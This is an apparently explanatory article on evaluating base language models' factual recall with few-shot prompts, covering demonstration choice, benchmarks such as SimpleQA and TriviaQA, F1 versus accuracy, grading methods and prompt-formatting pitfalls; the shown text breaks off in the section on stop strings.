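# Few-shot prompting of base language models to measure factual recall, and keeping the demonstrations out of the test set

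## Why base models are tested with examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by showing it a few solved examples before the case it has to solve. Evaluators use it mainly for base models, which have been pre-trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. One of its main uses is to measure factual recall, which is how often a model produces a fact from its weights (the numbers it learned in training), without searching or being given supporting text in the prompt.

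A demonstration is a solved question in the prompt. The target question is the unsolved question at the end, and the model's answer to it counts towards the score. A k-shot test has k demonstrations, so a 5-shot test has five and a zero-shot test has none. "Few-shot" means any small number of demonstrations, though early work used as many as a hundred.

Most people have only used tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or chat. These models answer the questions they are given. Whether a base model answers depends partly on chance, because of how it produces text.

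### What can follow a question

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give in a form equivalent to

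p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Pre-training adjusts the weights so that real text gets a high probability. Nothing in that objective singles out true statements or useful replies, and in real text a question often stands right before something other than its answer. Take a prompt that consists of one line:

```
Who designed the Sydney Opera House?
```

If the line came from a school worksheet, the text would go on like this:

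```
In what year did the building open?
Why did the first architect resign?
Name two other buildings from the same decade.
```

If it came from a quiz page, like this:

```
(a) Eero Saarinen
(b) Jørn Utzon
(c) Oscar Niemeyer
(d) Kenzo Tange
```

The correct answer is Utzon. The second continuation contains that name, but nothing in it identifies Utzon as the answer. An equally plausible continuation would be a forum thread in which someone replies that they need the answer too.

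These continuations are invented, but a real one looks much the same. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented tuned versions of GPT-3, the company's large base model from 2020, and attributed part of GPT-3's trouble to its being trained to predict the next word of internet text. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

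Base models differ in how often they answer a bare question rather than continue the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 bare mathematics questions to six base models and had another model judge whether each output was an answer or a continuation. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which is unusual for base models.

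Here is the opera house question again, after three demonstrations:

```
Question: Who painted The Night Watch?
Answer: Rembrandt

Question: Who discovered the moons of Mars?
Answer: Asaph Hall

Question: Who wrote The Master and Margarita?
Answer: Mikhail Bulgakov

Question: Who designed the Sydney Opera House?
Answer:
```

The likeliest continuation is now a person's name and a line break.

### What the demonstrations should and should not supply

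The three demonstrations make it clear that an answer comes next, that it runs to a word or two, that it names a person, and that it ends with the line (which lets the evaluator cut the output there). They contain nothing about Sydney or about architects. Utzon's name has to come from the weights. A rough way to write this down is

P(right answer) = P(a short answer follows) × P(it is the right one, given that a short answer follows)

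with both probabilities conditional on the prompt. Demonstrations are there to push the first factor towards one. The second factor is the thing a recall test is after, and a demonstration that gave away the answer to the target question would raise it for the wrong reason: the score would then partly measure copying.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, isolates the effect of examples on the form of the answer fairly well using a different kind of task. In this test, LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. A plain language model has no indication that the answer should be exactly one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% when the researchers rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank sentences and put several solved ones first. With only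 one solved passage it scored 72.5%, worse than with none, and Brown and colleagues suggest that models may need several examples to recognise the pattern. Their smallest model scored about 20 points lower few-shot than zero-shot, so demonstrations in an unfamiliar format can evidently hurt a weak model more than they help it.

Demonstrations do not fully control the form of a model's answers. *Gopher*, a base model with 280 billion parameters, tended to add extra information after its answers despite the demonstrations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that many of the model's correct answers were therefore counted as wrong.

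Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that even after "Question:" and "Answer:", a base model may produce a wrong answer because a wrong answer is plausible text. Textbooks deliberately print wrong solutions and then explain the mistake, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in an open pre-training corpus. They discuss tests of reasoning, but the point also applies to facts. Correct demonstrations make this kind of wrong answer less likely but don't rule it out. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a fact than a right answer is that it has the fact.

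### From blanks to questions

LAMA, the test that Petroni and colleagues built in 2019, had no demonstrations. They turned each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ____", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word for the blank. The blank fixed the answer's position and length, which is part of what demonstrations do now, but every answer had to be a single token from a common list of about 21,000. BERT-large, the best of the models they tried, ranked the right word first in 32.3% of cases on average over 41 relations from the Wikidata database, and in 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of".

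Some of the errors had little to do with factual knowledge. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", the model ranked "dogs" first, but the answer key had "dog". For an Australian politician's party, it ranked "Labour" above "Labor". Petroni and colleagues also found that other wordings of a sentence sometimes worked better than their own, and concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge.

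BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank, while GPT-style models use only the text before it, so fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate their recall, as *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out. Question-and-answer prompts suit GPT-style models better.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way, without changing its weights, on TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (real search queries) and WebQuestions (an older set of questions from the web). For each target question, they drew demonstrations at random from the same set's training portion. Another test, the Winograd pronoun puzzles, had no training portion, so they drew demonstrations from the test questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

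| Question set | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gain from zero- to few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 27.1 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3's few-shot score was higher than the 60.5% scored by T5-11B+SSM, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to answer such questions from memory. GPT-3 scored lower than T5-11B+SSM on the other two datasets.

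If the demonstrations gave away no answers, GPT-3 already had the facts behind most of that 27-point gain on WebQuestions but failed to produce them when given only the question. The results by model size fit this reading. On Natural Questions, 64 demonstrations raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 14.6% to 29.9%, and that of the smallest, with 125 million parameters, from 0.64% to 1.72%. A small model has few facts that demonstrations could help it produce. However, larger models also make better use of demonstrations in general, so these results are not proof.

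Demonstrations helped GPT-3 much less on TriviaQA than on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, differ from what the model met in pre-training, so it had more to learn from the examples. They suggest something similar for Natural Questions, and add that its fine-grained Wikipedia facts may exceed what the model could store, which would limit the score at any number of demonstrations. The scores in the table are consistent with the explanation about style. On Natural Questions, the first demonstration brings more than half of the gain. On WebQuestions, it brings 10.9 points and the later ones another 16.2, as one would expect if a single example were too little to establish an unusual convention.

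The answer keys may also have contributed. Brown and colleagues' TriviaQA example, about Marcel Duchamp, accepts more than a dozen strings, including "Duchampian", whereas their WebQuestions example accepts one. When a key accepts more answers, a model loses less by not knowing the expected form. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) also raises the possibility that GPT-3 had seen most of TriviaQA's test questions with their answers during pre-training, and a model needs no demonstrations to recall a pair it has memorised.

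Other models can gain more on TriviaQA from a demonstration. *Scaling Language Models* reports that one demonstration raised the score of a smaller, 7.1-billion-parameter relative of *Gopher* from 19.9% to 31.1%, three times GPT-3's gain from the same step. Both models were scored with the generous answer key, so the key cannot fully explain why GPT-3 gained so little. A model's training data and size must also matter.

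### Who needs the score of a base model

Almost nobody uses a base model as a product, and tests of tuned models have largely dropped examples from the prompt. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, dates the general switch to zero-shot testing to early 2025. Tuned models go back to work such as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which human raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

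Developers still need base-model scores to compare pre-training runs. Pre-training is expensive and gives a model most of its facts, so they want to measure the effect of a change in data or architecture before later training obscures it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, reports a 5-shot score of 31.6 for its base model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, against 27.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Base and 35.3 for Kimi-K2 Base. Its developers argue from the DeepSeek comparison that their model has more capability per parameter, since it has 196 billion parameters to DeepSeek's 671 billion. However, they copied the DeepSeek score from a third developer's report, and small differences in set-up can change such scores.

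The other users are researchers who want to know how tuning affected a model's knowledge. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found worse recall after tuning. They asked the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B for the areas of 100 places, took several samples per place, and kept the most common answer. The base model got 88% right, and the tuned model got 59% right in its chat format. This contrasts with OpenAI's 2022 description of its own tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, which implies that recall should survive or look better. OpenAI based that description on the fact that tuning took less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training.

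Khalil and Mourad prompted the base model with statements instead of a question. For example, one prompt listed complete sentences about the areas of other lakes and ended with "The total area of Vygozero is". The tuned model scored 58% on the same prompt, so the chat format did not explain its lower recall. Khalil and Mourad conclude that tuning made the model forget. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a fact missing from a dozen samples may still be in the weights, and the gap between the base and tuned models was only 8 points for the older Gemma 2 27B. They also chose each model's best prompt wording using the same 100 places they scored.

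*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested another kind of knowledge, statistics about populations, and found the opposite. The tuned models did as well as their base models or better overall in every family, though the tuned DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models did worse on some individual tasks. On several tasks the base model scored exactly zero and the tuned model did not. A score of exactly zero looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than like ignorance, and demonstrations are meant to keep the two from being confused.

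### Base models that have already seen instructions

All of this assumes that a base model was trained on questions and answers only as they occur in ordinary text, which is no longer true of many recent models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers of Qwen2.5 added question-answer pairs to the pre-training data, which would explain why those models answered every question without demonstrations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse with the usual demonstrations, averaging 23.8% on five mathematics tests with four of them in the prompt and 38.2% with the question alone.

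Newer comparisons are mixed. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), examples with worked reasoning lowered the Qwen3-8B base model's score on school mathematics from 97.65% to 92.95% but raised its score on medical calculations from 52.05% to 72.40%. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Mathematics and medical calculations are both reasoning tasks, so neither result transfers directly to recall.

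*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the practice in unusual detail. Between pre-training and the final tuning, the team trained its largest model in stages on about 1.9 trillion tokens that included instructions, conversations and records of agents at work. It tested most abilities of the resulting "base" checkpoints zero-shot. After the last stage, the model scored 92.1% on IFEval, which checks whether a model's output follows explicit instructions. Four fully tuned competitors scored in the same range. The team warns that such checkpoints have an advantage over other base models and are not directly comparable with them.

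Even in the earlier data, the team took high-quality web documents of more than 300 words and appended one to five questions about the text, each with its answer, under the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". A model trained on this data has been exposed to the pattern of a few-shot prompt many times before it is evaluated.

The word "base" in a results table no longer guarantees much about a model's training, and some base checkpoints have already seen instructions. This weakens the original reason for using demonstrations in recall tests, but they still fix the length and type of the answer and make it fairer to compare these checkpoints with ones that have not seen instructions. Running the same test zero-shot is an easy way to check how much of the score depends on the examples.

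## The question sets and how answers are graded

The choice of questions can change a recall score much more than the choice of prompt. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) tested Metis-1.6 Logos, a base model with ten billion parameters, on two sets of short factual questions, with five demonstrations each time. The model answered 60.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA and 3.4% on SimpleQA Verified. The grading rules also affect the score, though usually by only a few points.

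### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built SimpleQA at OpenAI because TriviaQA and similar sets had become too easy for large models (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). It has 4,326 questions. A typical one asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

Human annotators wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single, indisputable answer. They therefore asked "which city" instead of "where" and "what year" instead of "when". The answer had to stay the same over time and be findable by the end of 2023. A second annotator then answered each question independently. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the supporting links came from at least two websites.

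Wei and colleagues also wanted questions that GPT-4 would get wrong. While writing, each annotator saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. The other three could be right, but GPT-4o still answered only 38.2% of the finished set correctly. Late in the process, the researchers replaced one of the four models with the older GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions and made the set a little more useful for small models.

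To estimate SimpleQA's error rate, a third annotator answered 1,000 of its questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Fifteen were actually right, 13 were the annotator's mistakes, and the other 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or disagreement between reputable sources. About 3% of SimpleQA is therefore faulty, so a perfect model would score somewhat below 100%.

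SimpleQA has no training or development split. All 4,326 questions are test questions, so an evaluator who wants five solved examples in the same style has to write them, borrow them from another dataset, or take them from the test set.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut the set down in *SimpleQA Verified* because they found wrong answers in the key, an uneven mix of topics and many near-repeats. The table lists their steps in order.

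| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| (original SimpleQA) | | 4,326 |
| Shares a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too close to another question in meaning | 224 | 2,871 |
| Too close to another question in wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts use by AI developers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Over-represented answer type or topic | 637 | 1,218 |
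| Sources conflict, answer is not a number | 101 | 1,117 |
| Sources conflict, answer is a number | 44 | 1,073 |
| Too easy | 73 | 1,000 |

Every question in SimpleQA came with links to its sources. Where several questions shared a link, Haas and colleagues kept only one. This first step removed 28.5% of the questions.

For the second step, they used an embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. They treated two questions as near-repeats if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeded 0.77. For the third step, they compared the questions' words, giving rare words more weight, and checked every pair that scored above 0.4 by hand. Together, the three steps removed 1,662 questions, or 38.4% of the original set.

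The largest cluster that Haas and colleagues describe consists of 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, such as the founding years of Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840). These make up 2.7% of SimpleQA. Smaller clusters include eight questions about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about the season and episode of a *South Park* scene. Haas and colleagues suspect that many such clusters come from a single annotator and blame the annotators' incentives. The clusters are a problem for few-shot testing because a demonstration taken from SimpleQA can have dozens of similar questions among those scored.

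When Haas and colleagues had to choose which SimpleQA questions to keep for SimpleQA Verified, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. In the last step they dropped questions that all three had got right. Both choices made the set harder, while removing faulty questions made it easier, and the 13 tuned models they tested scored about the same on the two sets on average. But GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 3.5 and 4.4 points lower on SimpleQA Verified, and o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter the questions and the two Claude models are related to another, which probably explains their lower scores. A SimpleQA score is therefore a poor substitute for a SimpleQA Verified score, even though the questions overlap.

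SimpleQA Verified is also a single block, with no separate demonstration pool.

### TriviaQA and FACTS Parametric

TriviaQA is split into training, development and test questions. Evaluators can draw demonstrations from the training questions, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, and score the model only on the others.

TriviaQA's drawback is that large models now do almost equally well on it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which score between 82.8% and 85.6% on TriviaQA but between 28.3% and 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified. For comparing base models of a few billion parameters, TriviaQA is more informative. Llama 3.2 3B and Nanbeige 4.2 3B score 4.2% and 4.3% on SimpleQA Verified in Vollmer's tests, but 59.5% and 27.9% on TriviaQA.

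Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues built the newer FACTS Parametric set (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) from questions that reflect what many users want to know, choosing those on the least common topics. Some read like search queries ("kevin abstract hometown"). Every answer had to be in Wikipedia, which nearly all developers are thought to include in their training data. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to store or retrieve the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data. SimpleQA has no such rule, although Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of its questions.

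To make the set hard, Cheng and colleagues tested the questions on five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) without a search tool, and kept only the questions that none of the five answered correctly. Three human annotators then checked each remaining question. Comparisons between closed models remain fair because the filtering used none of them. However, the filtering makes the set harder for the five open models, and probably for closely related models, than for closed models with the same knowledge.

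The finished FACTS Parametric set has 2,104 questions, split into a public half and a private half of 1,052 each. Both halves are for scoring. The platform Kaggle runs the models on the private half, to guard against developers who fit their models to the public one. A developer testing a base model in-house has only the public half, so any demonstrations from FACTS Parametric would have to come from the same questions used for scoring.

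### Three grades and one number

In SimpleQA, an answer can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, because part of it contradicts the reference answer. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does any other reply that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

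Let c, i and n be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers. Two rates follow:

overall accuracy = c / (c + i + n)

accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + i)

A model can push up the second rate by answering only when it is sure, at the expense of the first. To get a single number, Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the smaller one. This is the F1 score, and it simplifies to

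F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Haas and colleagues' results for two tuned models show what this number can leave out. The counts below come from applying the reported percentages to the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% |
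| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 278 | 691 | 31 | 27.8% | 28.7% | 28.2% |

For Claude Opus 4, the formula gives 384 / (384 + 326 + 645), or 28.3%. The two F1 scores are nearly equal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 86 more correct answers and 528 more incorrect ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Opus 4's overall accuracy of 19.2% is hard to interpret as a measure of recall, because nobody can tell how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

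The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues report that o3 has a higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%) but a lower F1 score (57.6 against 59.7). GPT-5 declined to answer far more often. Cheng and colleagues use accuracy as their main metric.

### Why F1 adds nothing for a base model

Unless one of the demonstrations contains "I don't know", a base model with a few-shot prompt will hardly ever decline to answer. With n = 0, the formula becomes

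F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i) = c / (c + i)

which is plain accuracy. A base model that always answers and gets 30% right has an accuracy of 30% and an F1 score of 30%.

F1 is misleading when only one of the two models being compared declines questions. Suppose a base model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right and 700 wrong. Its tuned version gives the same 300 correct answers but declines 400 of the questions that the base model got wrong. The tuned model's F1 score is 600 / (600 + 600 + 400), or 37.5%, against the base model's 30%, even though both models produced the same facts.

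The formula also gives the confidence above which guessing raises a model's F1 score. Answering a question it would otherwise have declined, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if p is more than half the current F1 score. At an F1 score of 28%, for example, a 15% chance of being right is enough. This threshold is usually much lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give when they warn that F1 rewards guessing. A base model answers even the questions on which it has almost no chance, and each of these answers lowers its F1 score relative to declining. Overall accuracy doesn't penalize a wrong answer more than declining, so it is the better metric for comparing base models with tuned ones, provided the tuned models also try to answer everything.

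### Matching strings or asking another model

Answers can be graded by exact match or by a second language model, and exact match takes less compute. A script normalises the model's answer, usually by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation, then checks whether it is identical to one of the accepted answers. This works well for TriviaQA, whose answer key often lists many accepted forms. SimpleQA has only one reference answer per question, so Wei and colleagues use a model grader, which is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one of the three grades.

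Here is how the two methods treat some harmless variations, going by the instructions that Wei and colleagues give their grader:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Exact match | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 24, 1896 | 24 June 1896 | wrong | correct |
| Michelle Obama (asked for Barack Obama's wife) | Michelle | wrong | correct |
| Hyung Won Chung | Hyungwon Chung | wrong | correct |
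| San Francisco, California (asked for a city) | San Francisco | wrong | correct |

Dates make up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers and people's names another 24.1%. Both can be written in more than one way, so exact match can reject many right answers. Demonstrations reduce this problem by showing the model which format to use. If the solved examples write dates as "June 24, 1896", a base model will mostly do the same. This works only if the examples include a date, and a handful of randomly chosen demonstrations may not.

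Haas and colleagues found questions that asked for a month and year when the answer key gave a full date, and others that asked for a full date when the key gave only a month and year. They corrected the key. With the original key, a model that gave the date in the form requested would have failed an exact match.

Numbers are difficult for both methods. Wei and colleagues told their grader that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is "120k", this allows 115k and 124k. The rule leaves almost no room for error when the reference answer has seven significant figures. A model that answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

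The answer key in SimpleQA Verified includes the acceptable range for numeric answers. Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numeric answers by hand-made rules. They required an exact answer for 89, mostly small counts, and allowed a margin of about 1% for 84 and about 5% for 12 very large quantities. The remaining 16 were identifiers, codes or errors. On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4.

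Exact match doesn't work for the questions whose answers include a range, which make up almost a tenth of the set. A typical entry in the key is "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". No model will write that, so a script that compares whole strings would reject every answer to these questions. An evaluator who wants to avoid using a grader has to extract the number and the range first.

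Model graders make mistakes too, but apparently few. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. To find hard cases, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with a high degree of randomness and read those whose grades differed most. The difficulties came from long replies with extra information, approximate figures, claims that the answer does not exist, or partial refusals. A base model's one-line answer seldom contains any of these, so it should be easier to grade than a tuned model's answer.

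Different instructions can still lead to different grades. If a model names two possible pairs of Obama daughters without choosing between them, SimpleQA's grader should mark the answer incorrect, while SimpleQA Verified's should mark it not attempted. This difference changes F1 but not overall accuracy. Cheng and colleagues add a fourth grade, "unknown", for when the grader cannot decide, and average three grades for each response.

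### Telling a tuned model to guess

Tuned models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes the group's own runs of the benchmark, reports that when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 18% accuracy, however many of the answers it knew.

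On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction after each question, telling the model that the task is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers and asking for its single best guess. Epoch AI had tested nine wordings, as well as the question with no instruction, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired all scores from before the change.

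If the answers models already gave stay the same, a model that declined 64% of the questions and can guess 10% of those correctly gains 6.4 percentage points in accuracy, while one that declined 2% can gain at most 2. The instruction can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores, and it can make a tuned model look more knowledgeable although its weights are the same.

For a tuned model, the instruction does part of what demonstrations do for a base model. Without it, a comparison between a base model and its tuned version can't separate a loss of knowledge from a tendency to decline to answer. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy instead of F1, which also makes its numbers easier to compare with those of base models.

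### Published scores of base models

Most published scores of base models on these sets come from the models' developers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, tested its own model and three others on SimpleQA. *GLM-4.5* (2025), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, adds one more model. The table gives a selection from the larger sets of results.

| Benchmark | Base model | k | Metric, as labelled | Score (%) | Source |
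|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Kimi K2 | 5 | correct | 35.3 | Moonshot AI |
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | correct | 26.5 | Moonshot AI |
| SimpleQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | correct | 23.7 | Moonshot AI |
| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | correct | 10.3 | Moonshot AI |
| SimpleQA | GLM-4.5 | not given | exact match | 30.0 | *GLM-4.5* |
| SimpleQA Verified | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | exact match | 28.3 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
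| SimpleQA Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | exact match | 30.1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| SimpleQA Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | exact match | 55.2 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| FACTS Parametric | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | exact match | 27.1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| FACTS Parametric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | exact match | 33.9 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| FACTS Parametric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | exact match | 62.6 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
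| SimpleQA Verified | Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | normalised match | 6.7 | Vollmer |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemma 4 12B | 5 | normalised match | 5.8 | Vollmer |
| SimpleQA Verified | Metis-1.6 Logos | 5 | normalised match | 3.4 | Vollmer |
| SimpleQA Verified | Metis-1.6 Praxis | 5 | normalised match | 2.7 | Vollmer |

Rows are safe to compare if they share both a source and a benchmark. Moonshot AI used one protocol for its four models, DeepSeek used one framework and one setting for its three, and Vollmer used identical prompts and scoring for all of his.

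The GLM-4.5 row is harder to place. Its developers say they measured GLM-4.5 in their own framework, but they also print scores for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. The Kimi K2 scores match Moonshot AI's to the decimal on all nine benchmarks that the two tables share, so they are almost certainly copies. Moonshot AI labels Kimi K2's 35.3 on SimpleQA "correct", while *GLM-4.5* labels it "exact match". At least one label must be loose, and it is unclear how strictly GLM-4.5's own 30.0 was marked. The row probably belongs between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but the table is not enough to confirm that.

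Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2's 28.3 on SimpleQA Verified with DeepSeek-V3's 26.5 on SimpleQA is not a sound way to measure progress from one model to the next, because the questions, the number of demonstrations and the grading all differ.

Among the DeepSeek models, the gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro is far too large to be chance. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, which fits the idea that storing rare facts takes more parameters. Size cannot be the only factor, since V4-Flash beats V3.2, which is more than twice as large. V4-Flash leads V3.2 by only 1.8 points on SimpleQA Verified, which is small for a set of 1,000 questions, but by 6.8 points on FACTS Parametric.

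The small models all score so low that SimpleQA Verified barely separates them, with scores from 1.5% to 6.7% across Vollmer's two comparison groups. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a much higher score, 34.5%, for a tuned model with 30 billion parameters. Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.7% as a base model and 7.0% after tuning in Vollmer's tests. Training data, size and marking could all contribute, but their effects can't be separated because the two set-ups differ.

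*DeepSeek-V4* reports 25-shot scores on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, but its section on base models does not state where the demonstrations came from. Neither question set has a training portion that could have supplied them.

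## Writing the prompt

A badly written few-shot prompt rarely produces an error message. The model runs as usual and the score comes out too low. Here is a complete 3-shot prompt for a question from SimpleQA, with three demonstrations made up for the purpose:

```
Question: On what day, month, and year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?
Answer: November 7, 1940

Question: Who composed the opera Wozzeck?
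Answer: Alban Berg

Question: Which city hosted the 1928 Summer Olympics?
Answer: Amsterdam

Question: Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?
Answer:
```

If nothing stops it, a base model that knows the answer might write this (also made up) before it reaches a limit of about 30 tokens:

```
 Michio Sugeno

Question: In which country is Lake Bled?
Answer: Slovenia

Question: What is the name of the
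```

The evaluator's script cuts the output at the first line break and removes the space at the front:

```
Michio Sugeno
```

### The template and the separator

Published layouts differ only in small ways. For base models on TriviaQA, *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses five questions with their answers, followed by "Question:" and the target question, then "Answer:". *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first LLaMA base models, shortens the labels to "Q:" and "A:" and puts the line "Answer these questions:" at the top. The labels and the separator, here a blank line, should be the same for every demonstration and the target question, because the model needs a consistent pattern to continue.

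Tuned models usually get more instructions. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* asks them to answer as briefly as possible and introduces the target question with "Now answer the following question:". Some evaluation tools leave out the demonstrations altogether. In EvalScope's *SimpleQA* documentation, the default zero-shot prompt is "Answer the question:" followed by the question. A base model given that prompt may continue with something other than an answer.

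A more damaging mistake is to send the prompt through a chat template, which adds special markers for the user's and model's turns. A base model may not have been trained on these markers. The template also adds markers after "Answer:", so the prompt no longer ends where the answer should begin. The usual symptoms are full sentences, replies that start a conversation, and stray markup. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four base models on TriviaQA and 19 other benchmarks, avoided this by sending every prompt as plain text. Printing the exact text that reaches the model is enough to catch the mistake.

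### No space after the last "Answer:"

The prompt has to end with the colon, with no space after it. Most English tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows, so the model's next token should be something like " Mich", including the space. If the prompt already ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token and the model has to continue with "Mich" alone, a sequence that almost never appears in the training data. The extra space often comes from code that fills the template "Answer: {answer}" with an empty string for the target question.

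Xu, Liu and colleagues studied the general form of this problem, prompts that end partway through a token, in *Are you going to finish that?* (2026). When they gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin", it assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training, " processing" had always been a single token, so the unusual split indicated that a different word was coming.

They then asked models to repeat a sentence, with the beginning of the answer already written out. When that beginning ended partway through a token, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 89% to 16% on German sentences. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because they have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

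Xu and colleagues tested Chinese, German and program code, where words or symbols often end inside a token. They did not measure how a trailing space affects English recall questions, where the effect could be much smaller. In their experiments, the affected outputs often had an extra space, a missing character, or a different wording with the same meaning. A missing character or different wording would fail an exact match in a recall test. Removing all spaces from the end of the prompt has no downside.

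### The stop string and the token limit

A stop string is a piece of text that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. With one-line answers, a line break is the obvious choice. "Question:" also works, but only if the template labels questions that way and not with "Q:".

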